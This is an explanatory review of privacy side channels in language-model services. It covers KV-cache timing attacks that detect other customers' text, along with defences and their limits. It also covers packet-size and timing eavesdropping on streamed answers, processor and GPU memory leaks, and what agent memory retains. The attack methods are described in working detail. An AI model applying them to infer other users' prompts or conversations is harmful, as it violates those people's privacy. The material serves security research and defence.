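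The lower estimate depends on how much of each request is public and on the operator identifying that part correctly. If the operator marks a customer's file as public, the arrangement exposes it. The model also leaves out the cost of rejecting requests when the relay can't guarantee separation.

A more basic obstacle is that the provider has to enforce the label. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues reported that none of the providers they examined offered such enforcement to API customers. OpenAI had a suitable field, but documented it as a way to direct requests to the right machine, not as access control.

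By late November 2026, OpenAI recommended in its documentation using a separate value in this field for each customer, saying this helps prevent people from probing for each other's cache hits. This is a clear improvement for relays and for applications with many users. However, OpenAI describes the field mainly as a way to keep "separate cache accounting" for each customer, and doesn't explicitly promise that response times will reveal nothing. Until a relay adopts such a scheme, its customers can protect themselves by supplying their own provider keys, which requires an account with each provider.

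### How this compares with ordinary faults

Gu, Fahey, Sun and their colleagues all searched for text they had planted themselves, and none of them documents an attack on a real customer. Software faults have exposed users' data to other users without any attack. OpenAI described one in *March 20 ChatGPT outage* (2023). ChatGPT's servers kept account information in a conventional cache, unrelated to the KV cache, and read it with the open-source program redis-py. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply could stay in the connection and go to the next user.

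Some people saw the titles of other users' conversations, and possibly the first message of a new one. The fault may also have exposed the names, email addresses, payment addresses and partial card details of 1.2% of ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. It revealed readable information, in some cases with the owner's name, without anyone having to know the start of a text or guess the rest. A cache hit only confirms a guess about an unnamed customer.

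A relay adds a similar risk because it handles its customers' prompts in readable form before forwarding them. For most customers, the relay's logs and general security probably matter more than the chance that another customer will guess their text. Cache sharing is a greater concern for a company whose competitors have what they suspect is a copy of its system prompt or a confidential document, and want to know whether it is in use.

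Stored conversations also usually last much longer than caches. Anthropic must keep data from its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, for 30 days, 720 times its longest cache lifetime. If its automated safety systems flag a conversation, Anthropic may keep the prompts and answers for up to two years. An intruder who reached those records would get the text itself.

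## Can a shared cache hide its hits?

The simplest way to stop customers from detecting each other's text is to give each of them a separate cache. A server can keep a separate index of cached text for each customer, or keep one index and add a different cache salt to each customer's keys. Because vLLM chains its hashes, adding a salt to the first hash changes all the later ones. If Bob sends a document that Alice has already sent, the server finds no match and computes it again.

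Researchers have tried to avoid this repeated work by sharing only harmless text, reacting to suspicious behaviour, or sharing everything and delaying the answers. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) identifies a leak that most of these designs overlook, and proves a limit on how much customers can gain from a shared cache that hides its hits.

### What separation guarantees and costs

*Governing the KV Cache* proposes KVGov, a system that calculates each customer's salt from their verified identity and a secret key, so that nobody else can copy it. This adds about 1.3 microseconds per request.

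In a simulation, KVGov's salted cache reduced the success rate of three published attacks from 100% to zero. The paper acknowledges that both numbers are built into the simulation, where a correct guess always hits the shared cache and never hits the salted one. The guarantee comes from the hash function, which makes it practically impossible for two different salts to produce the same key. The simulation is more informative about a weaker defence, clearing the cache at the end of each session, under which two of the attacks still succeeded about 20% and 10% of the time.

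Salts don't work for semantic caches, which match texts by similarity. There, the operator has to give each customer a separate search index.

Sun and Xiao, who also worked on the relay study, agree that if each account has its own salt, users of other accounts can learn nothing from the cache, as long as the victim's own behaviour doesn't give the text away. But a relay's customers share an account, so the salt doesn't protect them from each other.

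Keeping customers' caches separate slows responses when customers send a lot of the same text. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* reports that, compared with a fully shared cache, separate caches lengthened the time to first token by 2.3% to 8.9% on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and by 8.3% to 38.9% on the 70-billion-parameter version, which takes longer to recompute a prefix. Yan and Zhang measured an increase of 44% to 46% on a 14-billion-parameter model, so the slowdown doesn't depend only on model size.

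How much benefit separate caches for each user would lose also depends on the kind of conversation. In one collection of chats, the reuse rate was 25% between users and only 7% within the same user's requests, so separate caches would lose most of the benefit. In a collection of longer conversations, the rates were 9% and 31%, so separate caches would keep most of it.

*Governing the KV Cache* suggests recovering much of the loss by adding the salt later in the text. Suppose every request starts with the same 2,000-token template, followed by 119 private tokens. The server can share the template and salt only the rest. The estimated time to first token is then 41.2 milliseconds, compared with 149.6 when nothing is cached and 32.8 when everything is. The share of the benefit that remains is

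$$\frac{149.6 - 41.2}{149.6 - 32.8} \approx 93\%.$$

This is an extrapolation, and vLLM currently accepts a salt only at the start. As with relays that share public instructions, the operator must also mark the private part correctly, and customers can still detect that others are using the template.

### Sharing only text that looks harmless

*Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* introduces SafeKV, a system that automatically decides what is private. At first, only the customer who created a cache block can reuse it. SafeKV then checks the text in the background, so the answer isn't delayed. It first searches for patterns such as email addresses and phone numbers, then uses a small language model to look for less obvious personal information. If the small model's result is uncertain, SafeKV sends the text and the earlier conversation to the service's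 own large model, which happens for fewer than 8% of requests. Other customers can reuse the block once it passes these checks.

In tests with long conversations on DeepSeek-R1, separate caches made the time to first token 118% longer than full sharing, while SafeKV made it 34% longer. For a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, the increases were 50% and 12%. In more than 94% of the measurement periods in the security tests, attackers couldn't reliably tell hits from misses.

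SafeKV depends on its detectors. The search patterns were less than 40% accurate. The small model was right about 97% of the time on ordinary examples, but only about half the time when the text was sensitive because of its context. The paper estimates the risk of a leak as if a secret had to get past all three detectors, but the large model never checks text that the small model confidently misjudged as harmless.

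As a second safeguard, SafeKV makes a shared block private again if its use looks like an attack. It checks this by dividing the number of customers who use the block by the number of hits. The paper is inconsistent about which ratios are suspicious, giving high ones in its description of the design and low ones in its security analysis. An attacker would lower the ratio by repeating the same guess from one account and raise it by using many accounts.

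In *CACHEPRUNE*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cut out only the sensitive tokens and share the passages between those tokens. In a collection of search questions with retrieved documents, they found that the users' own words made up 8.8% of the prompts and sensitive tokens only 0.2%, so the server could in principle share nearly everything. Several of these researchers had also worked on the PromptPeek attack.

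An ordinary prefix cache would have to stop sharing at the first sensitive token. CachePrune can keep sharing after that token because it reuses passages at any position and recomputes the tokens that depend most on the earlier text. Its time to first token was up to 4.5 times shorter than on a server that reused nothing. Separate caches for each customer would still reuse that customer's own text, so CachePrune's gain over them is probably smaller.

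With CachePrune, attackers couldn't recover any of the tokens marked as sensitive from cache hits, since the server never shares them. They recovered about 2% exactly and 6% in meaning by guessing from the surrounding text. Like SafeKV, CachePrune needs a detector to find the sensitive text. It also offers a stricter mode that treats everything the user writes as private and shares only system prompts and retrieved documents.

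Wu and colleagues assume that the attacker learns only whether the server reused a passage. But a passage's keys and values also carry traces of the text before it, which is how the KV-Repurpose testbed reproduced family names from passages that didn't contain them. CachePrune avoids passages that depend heavily on earlier text, which should reduce this risk, but its threat model doesn't cover the risk.

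### Reacting to suspicious reuse

CacheSolidarity, designed by Pennas and colleagues, records who created each block, without analyzing what the text means. When a second customer reuses a block, that customer gets the full benefit, but the server flags the block. From then on, customers can reuse the text up to the flagged block, but not anyone else's text beyond it.

Suppose Alice sends a form with her name at the end. Bob then sends the same form with his own name, so he reuses the cached wording and the server flags the last block of that wording. If Carol then sends the form with guesses at Alice's name, she can reuse the wording, but even a correct guess won't hit Alice's cache entry.

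In tests, CacheSolidarity reused up to 70% more of the cache than a system with separate caches, and latency was up to 30% lower. Pennas and colleagues also prove that an attacker can learn nothing about the text in other people's blocks from hits and misses, except from a hit on the first block, which has no earlier block for the server to flag, or on a block that nobody else has reused yet.

The researchers expect these exceptions to rarely matter. At most 1.35% of the prompts in any of their collections had sensitive information in the first block, and a language model seldom guessed hidden information on its first attempt. But this estimate applies only to an attacker who has to guess unknown text. Someone who already has a document and wants to know whether another customer sent it needs only one attempt, which the second exception allows.

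Sun and Xiao confirmed this with CacheSolidarity's published code, after fixing a fault that left old flags on reused blocks. They detected the first hit with an advantage of 0.98. The flags created a new leak, because a flag left by the victim's request changed how much of a later request could hit the cache. This leak gave an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98.

### Delaying the answers

Mirage, by Yan and Zhang, shares the whole cache and hides hits by delaying answers. An attacker recovering unknown text has to try many continuations of the same beginning, so Mirage counts how many each customer tries. By default, a customer can try one continuation of a sensitive beginning at full speed. If the customer quickly tries others, Mirage delays the answers, whether hits or misses, so that nearly all take as long as a slow miss.

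The defense delays every token of an answer by the same amount. If it delayed only the first token, the tokens produced in the meantime would arrive in a burst and reveal the delay. The graphics processor can work on other requests during the delay.

Three earlier attacks recovered up to 92%, 59% and 82% of their targets without protection, but none recovered more than 0.4% with Mirage. A customer's first request with a sensitive beginning took 150 milliseconds, about the same as without protection, compared with 418 milliseconds during an attack. On a heavily loaded server, Mirage also served about 1.6 times as many requests as separate caches did.

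A modified version worked on semantic caches. In a test, attackers correctly judged whether someone had asked about a topic 99% of the time without protection and 47% to 54% of the time with it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Yan and Zhang describe the defence as provable, but the proof is conditional. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between the token streams of a hit and a miss, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event the attacker might look for. An attacker who observes the answer to one guess can't detect a hit with an advantage above $\delta$. Yan and Zhang also prove that each delayed guess reveals at most $\delta$ bits.

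The proof doesn't establish how small $\delta$ is in practice. Yan and Zhang estimated it at about 0.06 from the score of a classifier trained to distinguish delayed hits from misses. Other classifiers, including one that used only the gaps between tokens, did better on a larger model. Converting their best score in the same way gives 0.26, though part of this may be noise.

The bound also doesn't apply to the first guess, which Mirage doesn't delay. Mirage makes unknown text much harder to reconstruct, but someone who already has the text can still check once whether it is in the cache.

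### Where the saved time goes

Most of these defences are designed to control what an attacker can learn from the request that gets the hit. Sun and Xiao instead studied what happens to the time the hit saves.

Serving programs process requests in steps. In each step, the program takes requests in order of arrival until it reaches a maximum number of tokens, runs the model once and sends out the results. All the common programs that Sun and Xiao examined work roughly this way by default. A cache hit leaves fewer tokens to process, so every request behind it moves forward by the same amount.

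On an idle vLLM server with Llama-3.1-8B, a 1,024-token cache hit made all 16 requests queued behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier, even though none of them contained the cached text. The server saved this time only once, but each of the 16 requests waited that much less.

Delaying the answer to an attacker's guess doesn't hide a cache hit if the server starts the next request as soon as it can, because the attacker can time other requests of their own. Sun and Xiao tested an idealised defence that made the hit request look exactly like a miss but didn't change the order or timing of the server's work. Their attack still had an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on vLLM and SGLang.

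Timing the later requests can reveal more than timing the guess itself. Because the server works in whole steps, a small saving can sometimes move a later request into an earlier step. In one test, a hit of 16 tokens made most of the later requests finish about 160 milliseconds earlier. Timing these requests gave an advantage of 0.99, compared with 0.07 for timing the guess.

### How well the attack works on a busy server

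Sun and Xiao also replayed real conversation traffic recorded on Microsoft's Azure cloud. In the second and third runs, when the server was at up to half its capacity, one guess was enough to tell whether a text of 256 tokens or more was cached, with an advantage of at least 0.98. A design flaw in the first run had lowered the advantage for 256-token texts to as little as 0.50.

The response time of the guess itself was much less useful. For a 1,024-token text, it gave an advantage of at most 0.19 when the server was at a quarter or half of its capacity. CacheSolidarity is meant to switch off its protection when hits and misses take about equally long, but later requests could still reveal the hit then.

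There was one false alarm in 782 trials. Allowing for chance, Sun and Xiao put the false-alarm rate below 0.61%. With that limit, at least 62% of the attacker's positive results would be right if one in 100 candidate texts is cached, and at least 14% if one in 1,000 is.

Detecting a shared document can also reveal something private. In another test, the attacker knew when the victim would ask a question and tried to determine which of four passages the server had retrieved to answer it. The attacker was right 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% of the time at half capacity, compared with 25% for random guessing. SafeKV and CachePrune may share passages like these, because the passages themselves contain nothing private.

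The attack became less reliable at higher loads. At three quarters of capacity, its advantage fell to between 0.66 and 0.98, mainly because the server had sometimes already deleted the victim's text. Requests from other customers can also spoil the measurement if they arrive at the wrong moment.

Short texts are harder to detect on servers that process more tokens per step. On graphics processors whose default limit on tokens per step was four times as high, the advantage for 1,024-token texts was only 0.14 to 0.45. Spreading requests over several machines also made detection harder. When a system assigned requests to four machines without regard to the cache, one guess gave an advantage of at most 0.11 for these texts. But honest customers also miss the cache more often in such a system, so they lose the same share of the cache's benefit.

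Sun and Xiao did not test any commercial service. Their attack only checks for text the attacker already has, and they do not claim it can reconstruct an unknown prompt.

Random delays have to be very long to hide the signal. *Governing the KV Cache* tested 20 milliseconds of noise, and the attack still had an advantage of nearly 0.99 or more when the server was at up to half capacity. Reducing the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server took delays averaging between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per answer, which is 9 to 16 times as long as the time a hit saved later requests.

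### A limit on what customers can gain

Sun and Xiao's theorem explains why better delays can't fully solve the problem. If customers get faster answers because of other people's text, they can observe the difference and may learn something about that text from it.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the permitted leakage, meaning the largest advantage with which anyone within the service's rate limits can tell whether another account used a particular text. Suppose $k$ other accounts used the text. Let $U$ be a measure of how well the service works for one customer, such as response time, with values in a range of width $R$. The average effect of sharing on this customer is then limited by

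$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{shared}}] - \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{fresh}}]\,\bigr| \le R\,k\,\varepsilon.$$

In the "fresh" case, the $k$ accounts sent unrelated text of the same length, so the customer cannot reuse any of it. The proof replaces the text in one account at a time. Each replacement changes the probabilities of what the customer observes by at most $\varepsilon$, so all $k$ replacements change them by at most $k\varepsilon$.

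For example, if response times range from 0 to 2 seconds, three other accounts used the text, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, sharing can make the customer's answers at most $2 \times 3 \times 0.01 = 0.06$ seconds faster on average. With 100 other accounts, the limit is 2 seconds, which is the whole range and so no restriction. The theorem limits the savings most when few accounts use the text. It leaves open whether a template used by hundreds of customers could save a lot of time while revealing very little about each of them.

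The theorem holds however the provider uses customers' identities, but it has other conditions:

- The customer who benefits must stay within the rate limits.
- The other accounts' answers must have fixed lengths.
- Their later requests may depend on when an answer arrives, but not on what it contains.

Real chats usually break the last condition, because people respond to what the model wrote. But the resulting leak would exist even with separate caches. Sun and Xiao also exclude mixture-of-experts models, in which the text determines which parts of the model run. Their attack nevertheless worked on the one such model they tested.

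If no leakage is permitted, $\varepsilon$ is zero and customers gain nothing from each other's text, but the provider can still save computation. Sun and Xiao describe a server that also runs a copy of its scheduler, the program that decides which requests to process next. The copy treats every hit on another account's text as a miss. The server skips the cached work but waits to release each answer until the copy would have finished it. This leaks nothing on a single server if the timing is exact and no answer depends on which other requests the server is processing. The vLLM version they used can't guarantee the second condition.

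Exact timing is also difficult because the provider knows only roughly how long the skipped work would have taken. To be safe, it has to lengthen every step that might contain a hit, even if none occurs. In one of Sun and Xiao's examples, the added pauses cancel out the time saved by a 1,024-token hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds, and then keep adding up. Hardware is another problem, since the graphics processor in a small test ran slightly faster after being idle. With steps lengthened by 2%, the attacker could still detect hits with an advantage of 0.55.

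Sun and Xiao recommend a separate salt for each trust domain, a group of people who don't need protection from each other. A provider often can't tell which users belong to the same domain, so the relay or application that knows should supply the salt. They also recommend that providers who share a cache between domains make sharing an explicit choice and state how much it leaks.

### Why Mirage's proof does not settle the matter

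The designs make different assumptions about what an attacker can observe.

| Design | Text that customers share | What the attacker observes, according to the designers | Still detectable, according to Sun and Xiao |
|---|---|---|---|
| KVGov, salt at the start | None | Time to first token of their own requests | Nothing, if each account has its own salt |
| SafeKV | Text that passes the detectors | Response times of their own requests | Any text that customers share |
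| CachePrune | Text outside the sensitive tokens | Whether the server reused cached text | Retrieved documents |
| CacheSolidarity | Text up to a flagged block | Hits and misses for each request | First hits and flags |
| Mirage | All text | The timing of every token in their own answers | Not tested |

Mirage's bound limits only what an attacker learns from the answer to a guess. Sun and Xiao count everything the attacker's accounts observe afterwards, including the timing of requests with unrelated text, so their results don't contradict the bound.

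If several guesses sent together have the same sensitive beginning, Mirage releases the answers in random order, so the order doesn't show which guess was right. But it doesn't delay requests with unrelated text. Yan and Zhang consider it an advantage that the graphics processor can use the saved time for other waiting requests. Sun and Xiao's attack gets its signal from those other requests.

Sun and Xiao did not test Mirage or include it in their list of defences; both papers appeared in November 2026. Their idealised defence hides the hit request perfectly, while Mirage hides it only approximately. Both let the server move on to other work immediately. Sun and Xiao's attack would therefore probably work against Mirage too, but this still needs a direct test.

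## What leaks through network traffic and hardware?

Giving each customer a separate cache doesn't protect against someone who watches the connection between a customer and the service. An internet provider, a government agency or a person on the same Wi-Fi network can record every packet of an answer. When a computer runs its own model, another program on that computer can make similar observations through the hardware. These attackers mostly learn about the model's answer and have to infer the user's prompt from it.

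### Why encryption hides words but not their length

Chat services encrypt their traffic with TLS, the standard protocol for secure web connections. The ciphers they typically use scramble the bytes of a message without changing how many there are, apart from a fixed addition $C$:

$$\text{size of encrypted message} = \text{size of original message} + C$$

Packet sizes can reveal token lengths because most services stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* gives an example in which a user asks a Llama 2 model about Portugal. The first packet of the answer carries the token "Port" and has a length of 95, and the second carries "ug" and has a length of 93. Subtracting 91 from each leaves 4 and 2, the number of letters in the tokens. Some services resend the whole answer so far with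 every new token, so an eavesdropper subtracts the size of each message from that of the next to find the new token's length.

Encryption also doesn't hide the time between packets, which depends on how quickly the model produces each token and on network delays.

### Guessing the wording from token lengths

Many different sentences can have the same sequence of token lengths. If the blanks in "She has a ___ and a ___" stand for a four-letter and a five-letter noun, there are at least 880 × 905 = 796,400 ways to fill them. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, trained a language model to translate sequences of lengths into likely sentences. The model learned from GPT-4's answers, which reuse many stock phrases, and used each reconstructed sentence as context for the next.

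They tested it on 10,000 other GPT-4 answers:

| Text | Similar topic | Nearly the same wording | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening segment, usually a sentence | 53% | 27% | 13% |
| Whole answer | 38% | 9% | 1% |

The paper's abstract gives the 53% and 27% as results for "responses", but both figures apply only to the openings of responses. The standard for a similar topic was also lenient. A sentence about alcohol's harmful effect on sleep patterns counted as a success when the original was about liver function, although an eavesdropper looking for a medical condition would have got the wrong one.

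The attack's success rate for openings fell from 53% to 28% on topics missing from the training data, and it was only 5% when the researchers trained the model on general web text instead of GPT-4's answers. The attack's rate was 36% to 38% on real traffic from ChatGPT's website and 18% on OpenAI's programming interface, which sent tokens in pairs. Cloudflare reproduced the researchers' examples but found that accuracy varied greatly with other prompts and models. It also points out that the eavesdropper can't check a reconstruction, whereas an attacker with a model's activations can test every token against them.

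Weiss and colleagues notified the affected providers in February 2024, and most fixed the problem within a month. Perplexity, Writesonic, CKSource and Anthropic hadn't replied after six weeks. Cloudflare fixed it by adding filler text of random length to each message.

### Recognising a topic

An eavesdropper who only wants to know whether a conversation is about a particular topic has an easier task. For *Whisper Leak*, two Microsoft researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to 28 commercial models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on the size and timing of the packets, then tested them on versions of the question that the classifiers hadn't seen.

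The researchers scored the classifiers by averaging the share of correct alarms over all levels of sensitivity. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing would score about 50% here. The researchers report that 17 models scored above 98%, but their detailed results show only 13 at 98% or more, and 17 above 97%. Packet sizes were usually much more useful than timing. For GPT-4o mini on OpenAI's own service, a classifier using sizes alone scored 98.6%, although OpenAI had fixed the token-length leak the year before.

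The unrelated questions covered subjects as different as rainbows and coding courses, so the test doesn't show whether a classifier could distinguish money laundering from a similar subject, such as tax fraud.

### Why a rare topic produces false alarms

Suppose an agency monitors a million conversations, 100 of them about the topic. Its classifier detects half of these and wrongly flags one in 2,343 of the others. The agency gets 50 correct alarms and about 427 false ones, so only 10.5% of its alarms are correct. If 10,000 of the conversations were about the topic, the same classifier would produce 5,000 correct alarms and about 423 false ones, and 92% would be correct.

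*Whisper Leak* reports a precision of 10.5% for four models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, when the classifier has to find half of the target conversations and there are 10,000 unrelated conversations for each target. This corresponds to one false alarm among 2,343 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the 11,716 in the experiment.

The paper's main result is that for 17 models, every alarm was correct when the classifier only had to find a fifth of the target conversations. But if the test included about 2,343 unrelated conversations and none set off a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one in 780. At that rate, the agency would get 20 correct alarms and about 1,280 false ones, so fewer than 2% would be correct. The real share could be anywhere between that and 100%. In its announcement of *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft warns that the estimates are projections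 limited by the amount of test data.

An agency could reduce false alarms by waiting until the classifier flags the same person several times. The researchers mention this but didn't test it.

### What speculative decoding adds

Many services use speculative decoding to answer faster. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, which takes much less time than producing them one by one. If the large model accepts the draft, the service can send several tokens together. If not, it discards the draft from the first rejected token onwards and continues from there. Predictable passages therefore arrive in bursts and difficult ones more slowly, so the timing of the traffic depends on the text.

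Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, used the time between packets to infer what a conversation contained. On open-source systems, they could distinguish two known prompts almost perfectly and identify a general topic, such as medical advice or programming, with over 90% precision. They learned less on ChatGPT and Claude, but could still distinguish between specific messages or identify the user's language. They reported the attack to OpenAI in January 2024 and to Anthropic in April.

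They also recovered phone numbers and credit card numbers from prompts on open-source systems, but to do this they had to control part of the user's messages. A company might have that control if its app adds its own text to a user's private input. The app would also have to send many requests on the user's behalf.

Packet sizes reveal the same pattern, because a packet with several accepted tokens is larger, and they are less sensitive to network delays. Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, tested this with 50 medical questions that the attacker knew in advance. When the model's answers varied little, the attacker identified the right question 78% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of speculative decoding, compared with 2% for random guessing. With more varied answers, accuracy on a vLLM server fell from 78% to 24%. An attacker who didn't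 know the questions and trained on other questions about common diseases identified the disease or symptoms 20% to 40% of the time.

These attacks identify a question or topic but don't recover its wording. However, one type of speculative decoding, REST, can expose exact text to an ordinary customer. It drafts tokens by looking up likely continuations in a collection of existing text. A customer could extract the collection's contents at more than 25 tokens per second by observing which drafts the model accepts. In the tests with medical questions, REST used a collection of 120,000 conversations. If a provider filled such a collection with its customers' chats, this attack could presumably recover parts of them word for word.

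### What padding and batching achieve

The table compares defences against the packet-size attacks. For *Whisper Leak*, it gives the classifier's score on GPT-4o mini, one of the hardest models to protect. For Wei and colleagues, it gives the reduction in the attacker's accuracy.

| Defence | Tested by | Effect on the attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler of random length | *Whisper Leak* | Score falls from 97.5% to 92.9% | Extra data |
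| Five tokens per message, simulated | *Whisper Leak* | Score falls from 98.2% to 94.8% | Text appears in larger steps |
| Fake packets, simulated | *Whisper Leak* | Score falls from 98.1% to 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |
| Combining the tokens of several decoding steps | Wei and colleagues | Up to 50% less accurate | Text appears later |
| Filler of random length | Wei and colleagues | 70% less accurate | Up to 8.7 times the data |
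| Making all packets the same size | Wei and colleagues | 98% less accurate | 230 times the data |

Making all packets the same size is by far the most effective of these defenses. At 4.5 characters per token, a 1,000-token answer contains about 4.5 kilobytes of text, and 230 times that is about one megabyte. This is little data for one user, but it adds up for a provider that sends billions of answers. Equal sizes also don't hide the timing of the packets.

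Making all tokens the same length isn't enough to hide the questions, because the number of tokens in each packet still varies. Wei and colleagues identified more than half of the questions even after doing this.

In *Whisper Leak*'s simulations, sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the other models. Grouping seemed to help less in services that already used it. The classifiers still scored 99% on two of Alibaba's Qwen models, which sent about 4.4 tokens per message, and 84% on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55.

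Microsoft now adds random filler on Azure and considers the attack no longer a practical risk there. However, the attack scored 92.9% on one model with filler, almost the same as its 93.4% on that model without filler in the main experiment, which used different data. If a classifier with the 93.4% score looked for a topic that appears in one of every 10,000 conversations and caught a tenth of those conversations, only 2.3% of its alarms would be correct. Microsoft's judgement is therefore reasonable for very rare topics, but more common topics could still be at risk.

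By November 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had introduced defences. Some other providers had declined to, and several hadn't responded. Users can protect themselves by turning streaming off where the service allows it. The whole answer then arrives at once, and an eavesdropper sees only the answer's total size and how long it took. The total time can still reveal some information, such as which language the model translated a text into.

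### Reading a local model's answers through the processor

When a model runs on the user's own computer, conversations don't travel over the network, but other programs on the computer may still be able to learn about them. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory, also called a cache. When one program's data pushes out another's, the second program can detect this because its data takes longer to load.

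*Detokenization Leaks*, published in September 2026, applies this to the last step of producing an answer, which is turning the model's token numbers into text. The processor looks up each number in a table, even if the model runs on a graphics card. Different tokens are in different places in the table, so each lookup affects a particular part of the processor's cache.

The signal is very coarse. The attacking program can distinguish only 64 parts of the cache, while Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each part corresponds to about 2,000 tokens. A classifier given a single observation identified the right token less than 1% of the time. The researchers, two of whom had worked on the token-length attack, again trained a language model to turn the whole sequence of observations into likely text.

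The attacking program needs no administrator rights, but it must run on the same processor core as the model software, which is possible on processors that run two programs on one core at once. The program must also send its own requests to the model to learn which observations correspond to which tokens. Many local model servers accept requests from any program on the computer. In one test, about six minutes of requests were enough. What the program learns becomes useless when the model server restarts.

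GPT-4.1 mini judged whether the reconstructions revealed the original text. It accepted 57% to 87% of reconstructed complete answers in general conversations and 60% to 93% in medical ones. It was instructed to accept even partial matches in topic or style, so these rates overstate how much an attacker would learn. For example, it accepted a sentence about cyanobacteria and fungi as a reconstruction of one about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome. Still, in the most favourable medical test, 36% of the reconstructed openings were identical to the originals.

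For these tests, the researchers matched separately recorded cache measurements to existing texts. They also attacked a running copy of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. The judge accepted 30% of the openings in that attack, compared with 62% in the equivalent controlled test. The 30% result is probably a better guide to the real risk.

Preventing two programs from sharing a core would block the attack, but it can reduce performance by 25% to 35%. Restarting the server often, or rearranging the table while it runs, only forces the attacker to learn the correspondence again. The researchers reported the attack to the maintainers of the two affected libraries, llama.cpp and Hugging Face's, but don't mention a fix.

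Earlier attacks observed which entries a model read from its embedding table, which gave a clearer signal but required less common conditions. *I Know What You Said* works only if the CPU does this lookup and the attacker's program shares the memory that holds the model, so it fails when the whole model is on a graphics card. *Spill the Beans* (Adiletta and Sunar, 2025) partially recovered API keys but required an unusual memory setting.

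### Expert selection and leftover memory

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. The choice of experts depends on the text, so a program that observes which ones are active can learn about the conversation. *MoEcho* (Ding and colleagues, 2025) used this to infer prompts and reconstruct answers. According to *Detokenization Leaks*, one version of the attack reads performance counters on the graphics card, which record how busy its components are. The other runs on the main processor and requires shared access to the memory that holds the experts.

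Operators can block the first version by restricting the counters to administrators, and the second by not sharing the experts' memory between programs. These measures stop the attacker from observing which experts the model chooses, but the choice still depends on the text. Models without experts, such as most versions of Llama, don't have this leak.

In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed a fault called LeftoverLocals. Some graphics processors from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination didn't clear a small working memory when they switched between programs, so another program on the same processor could read what a language model had left there. On one AMD card, about 181 megabytes leaked for each question to a 7-billion-parameter model.

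The leftover data included the model's last activations. An attacker who knew which open model was running could multiply these activations by the model's public output matrix, as the model itself does, to get the tokens of the answer. This recovered the wording much more directly than guessing from token lengths or cache traces.

By the time of the disclosure, Apple had fixed the problem in its newest chips, Qualcomm and Imagination had released fixes for some products, and AMD was still working on one. Clearing the memory between programs removes the leftover data completely, while random padding only makes a signal harder to read. Older devices that never receive the update remain exposed.

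## What stays in retained state and agent memory?

Commercial services usually delete a KV cache within a day because they keep it only to save computation. An assistant meant to remember details about a user a month later has to store something for much longer, and what it stores determines what happens when the user wants a fact deleted.

### Four ways to carry the past forward

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, give the example of Alice, who tells her assistant her new door code and later asks it to forget the message. The simplest assistant stores the conversation and resends the text to the model with each request. Others have the model write summaries and short facts about Alice, and add the relevant ones to later prompts. A service can also save the KV cache or the recurrent state and continue from that.

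| What the service keeps | Who can inspect it | What deleting the message removes | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed text | Anyone with access to the chat history | The message | Later messages that repeat the code or hint at it |
| Written notes | Anyone with access to the memory store | The message | Summaries, facts and search vectors derived from it |
| Saved KV cache | Nobody directly, but someone with the weights can reconstruct the text | The entries for the message's own tokens | Traces in the entries for all later tokens |
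| Recurrent state | Nobody directly, but a trained classifier can infer some facts | Nothing, because no entry belongs to a single message | The code's contribution to the whole state |

### What a small part of the recurrent state reveals

Luo, Shao and colleagues could reconstruct text from a KV cache because each entry belongs to one token. Recurrent state has no per-token entries, so Fu and colleagues tried to infer particular facts from it rather than recover the wording. They wrote histories for 128 invented people. Each history contained a private fact with four possible values and one of four hidden rules for answering a certain command.

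A small version of IBM's Granite model read the histories. The attacker received 8,192 of the 5.5 million numbers in the model's recurrent state, or 0.149%, each reduced to a whole number from 0 to 8. A simple classifier, trained on data from 96 of the people, made predictions for the other 32. It got the private fact right 68.8% of the time in one run and 82.8% in another, and it got the rule right every time. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Strong noise lowered the classifier's accuracy to about 37–42% for the fact and 69–71% for the rule.

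The perfect score for the rule calls for some caution because Fu and colleagues recorded the state just after the user had sent the command, when the model was about to apply the rule. In a larger test with Qwen3.5-2B, they recorded it before any question about the facts or rules. In that test, the classifiers identified one private fact 84% and 89% of the time, but a second fact only 43% and 34%, and the three rules between 35% and 50%. The timing may explain much of the difference, although the models and histories also differed.

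In all these tests, the attacker chose among four known values and had labelled examples from other people. Nobody has yet reconstructed a message from recurrent state in this way.

Fu and colleagues also tried to recover personal attributes, using 7,823 comments by 300 synthetic authors. They estimated an author's age from 0.174% of Qwen's recurrent state with an average error of 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median. They also predicted sex, relationship status and education more accurately than by always guessing the most common answer. Real people's messages may reveal more or less than these synthetic comments.

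### Whether the information lasts and affects answers

To test how long the information lasts, Fu and colleagues trained a classifier on the state at the start of a conversation, then applied it without retraining after up to 24 further turns on public topics. After 24 turns, it still identified the private fact 42.2% of the time and the rule 45.3% of the time. In control conversations with the same public text and length, but a different private fact and no rules, its predictions matched the original fact 21.1% of the time and the original rule 25.8% of the time.

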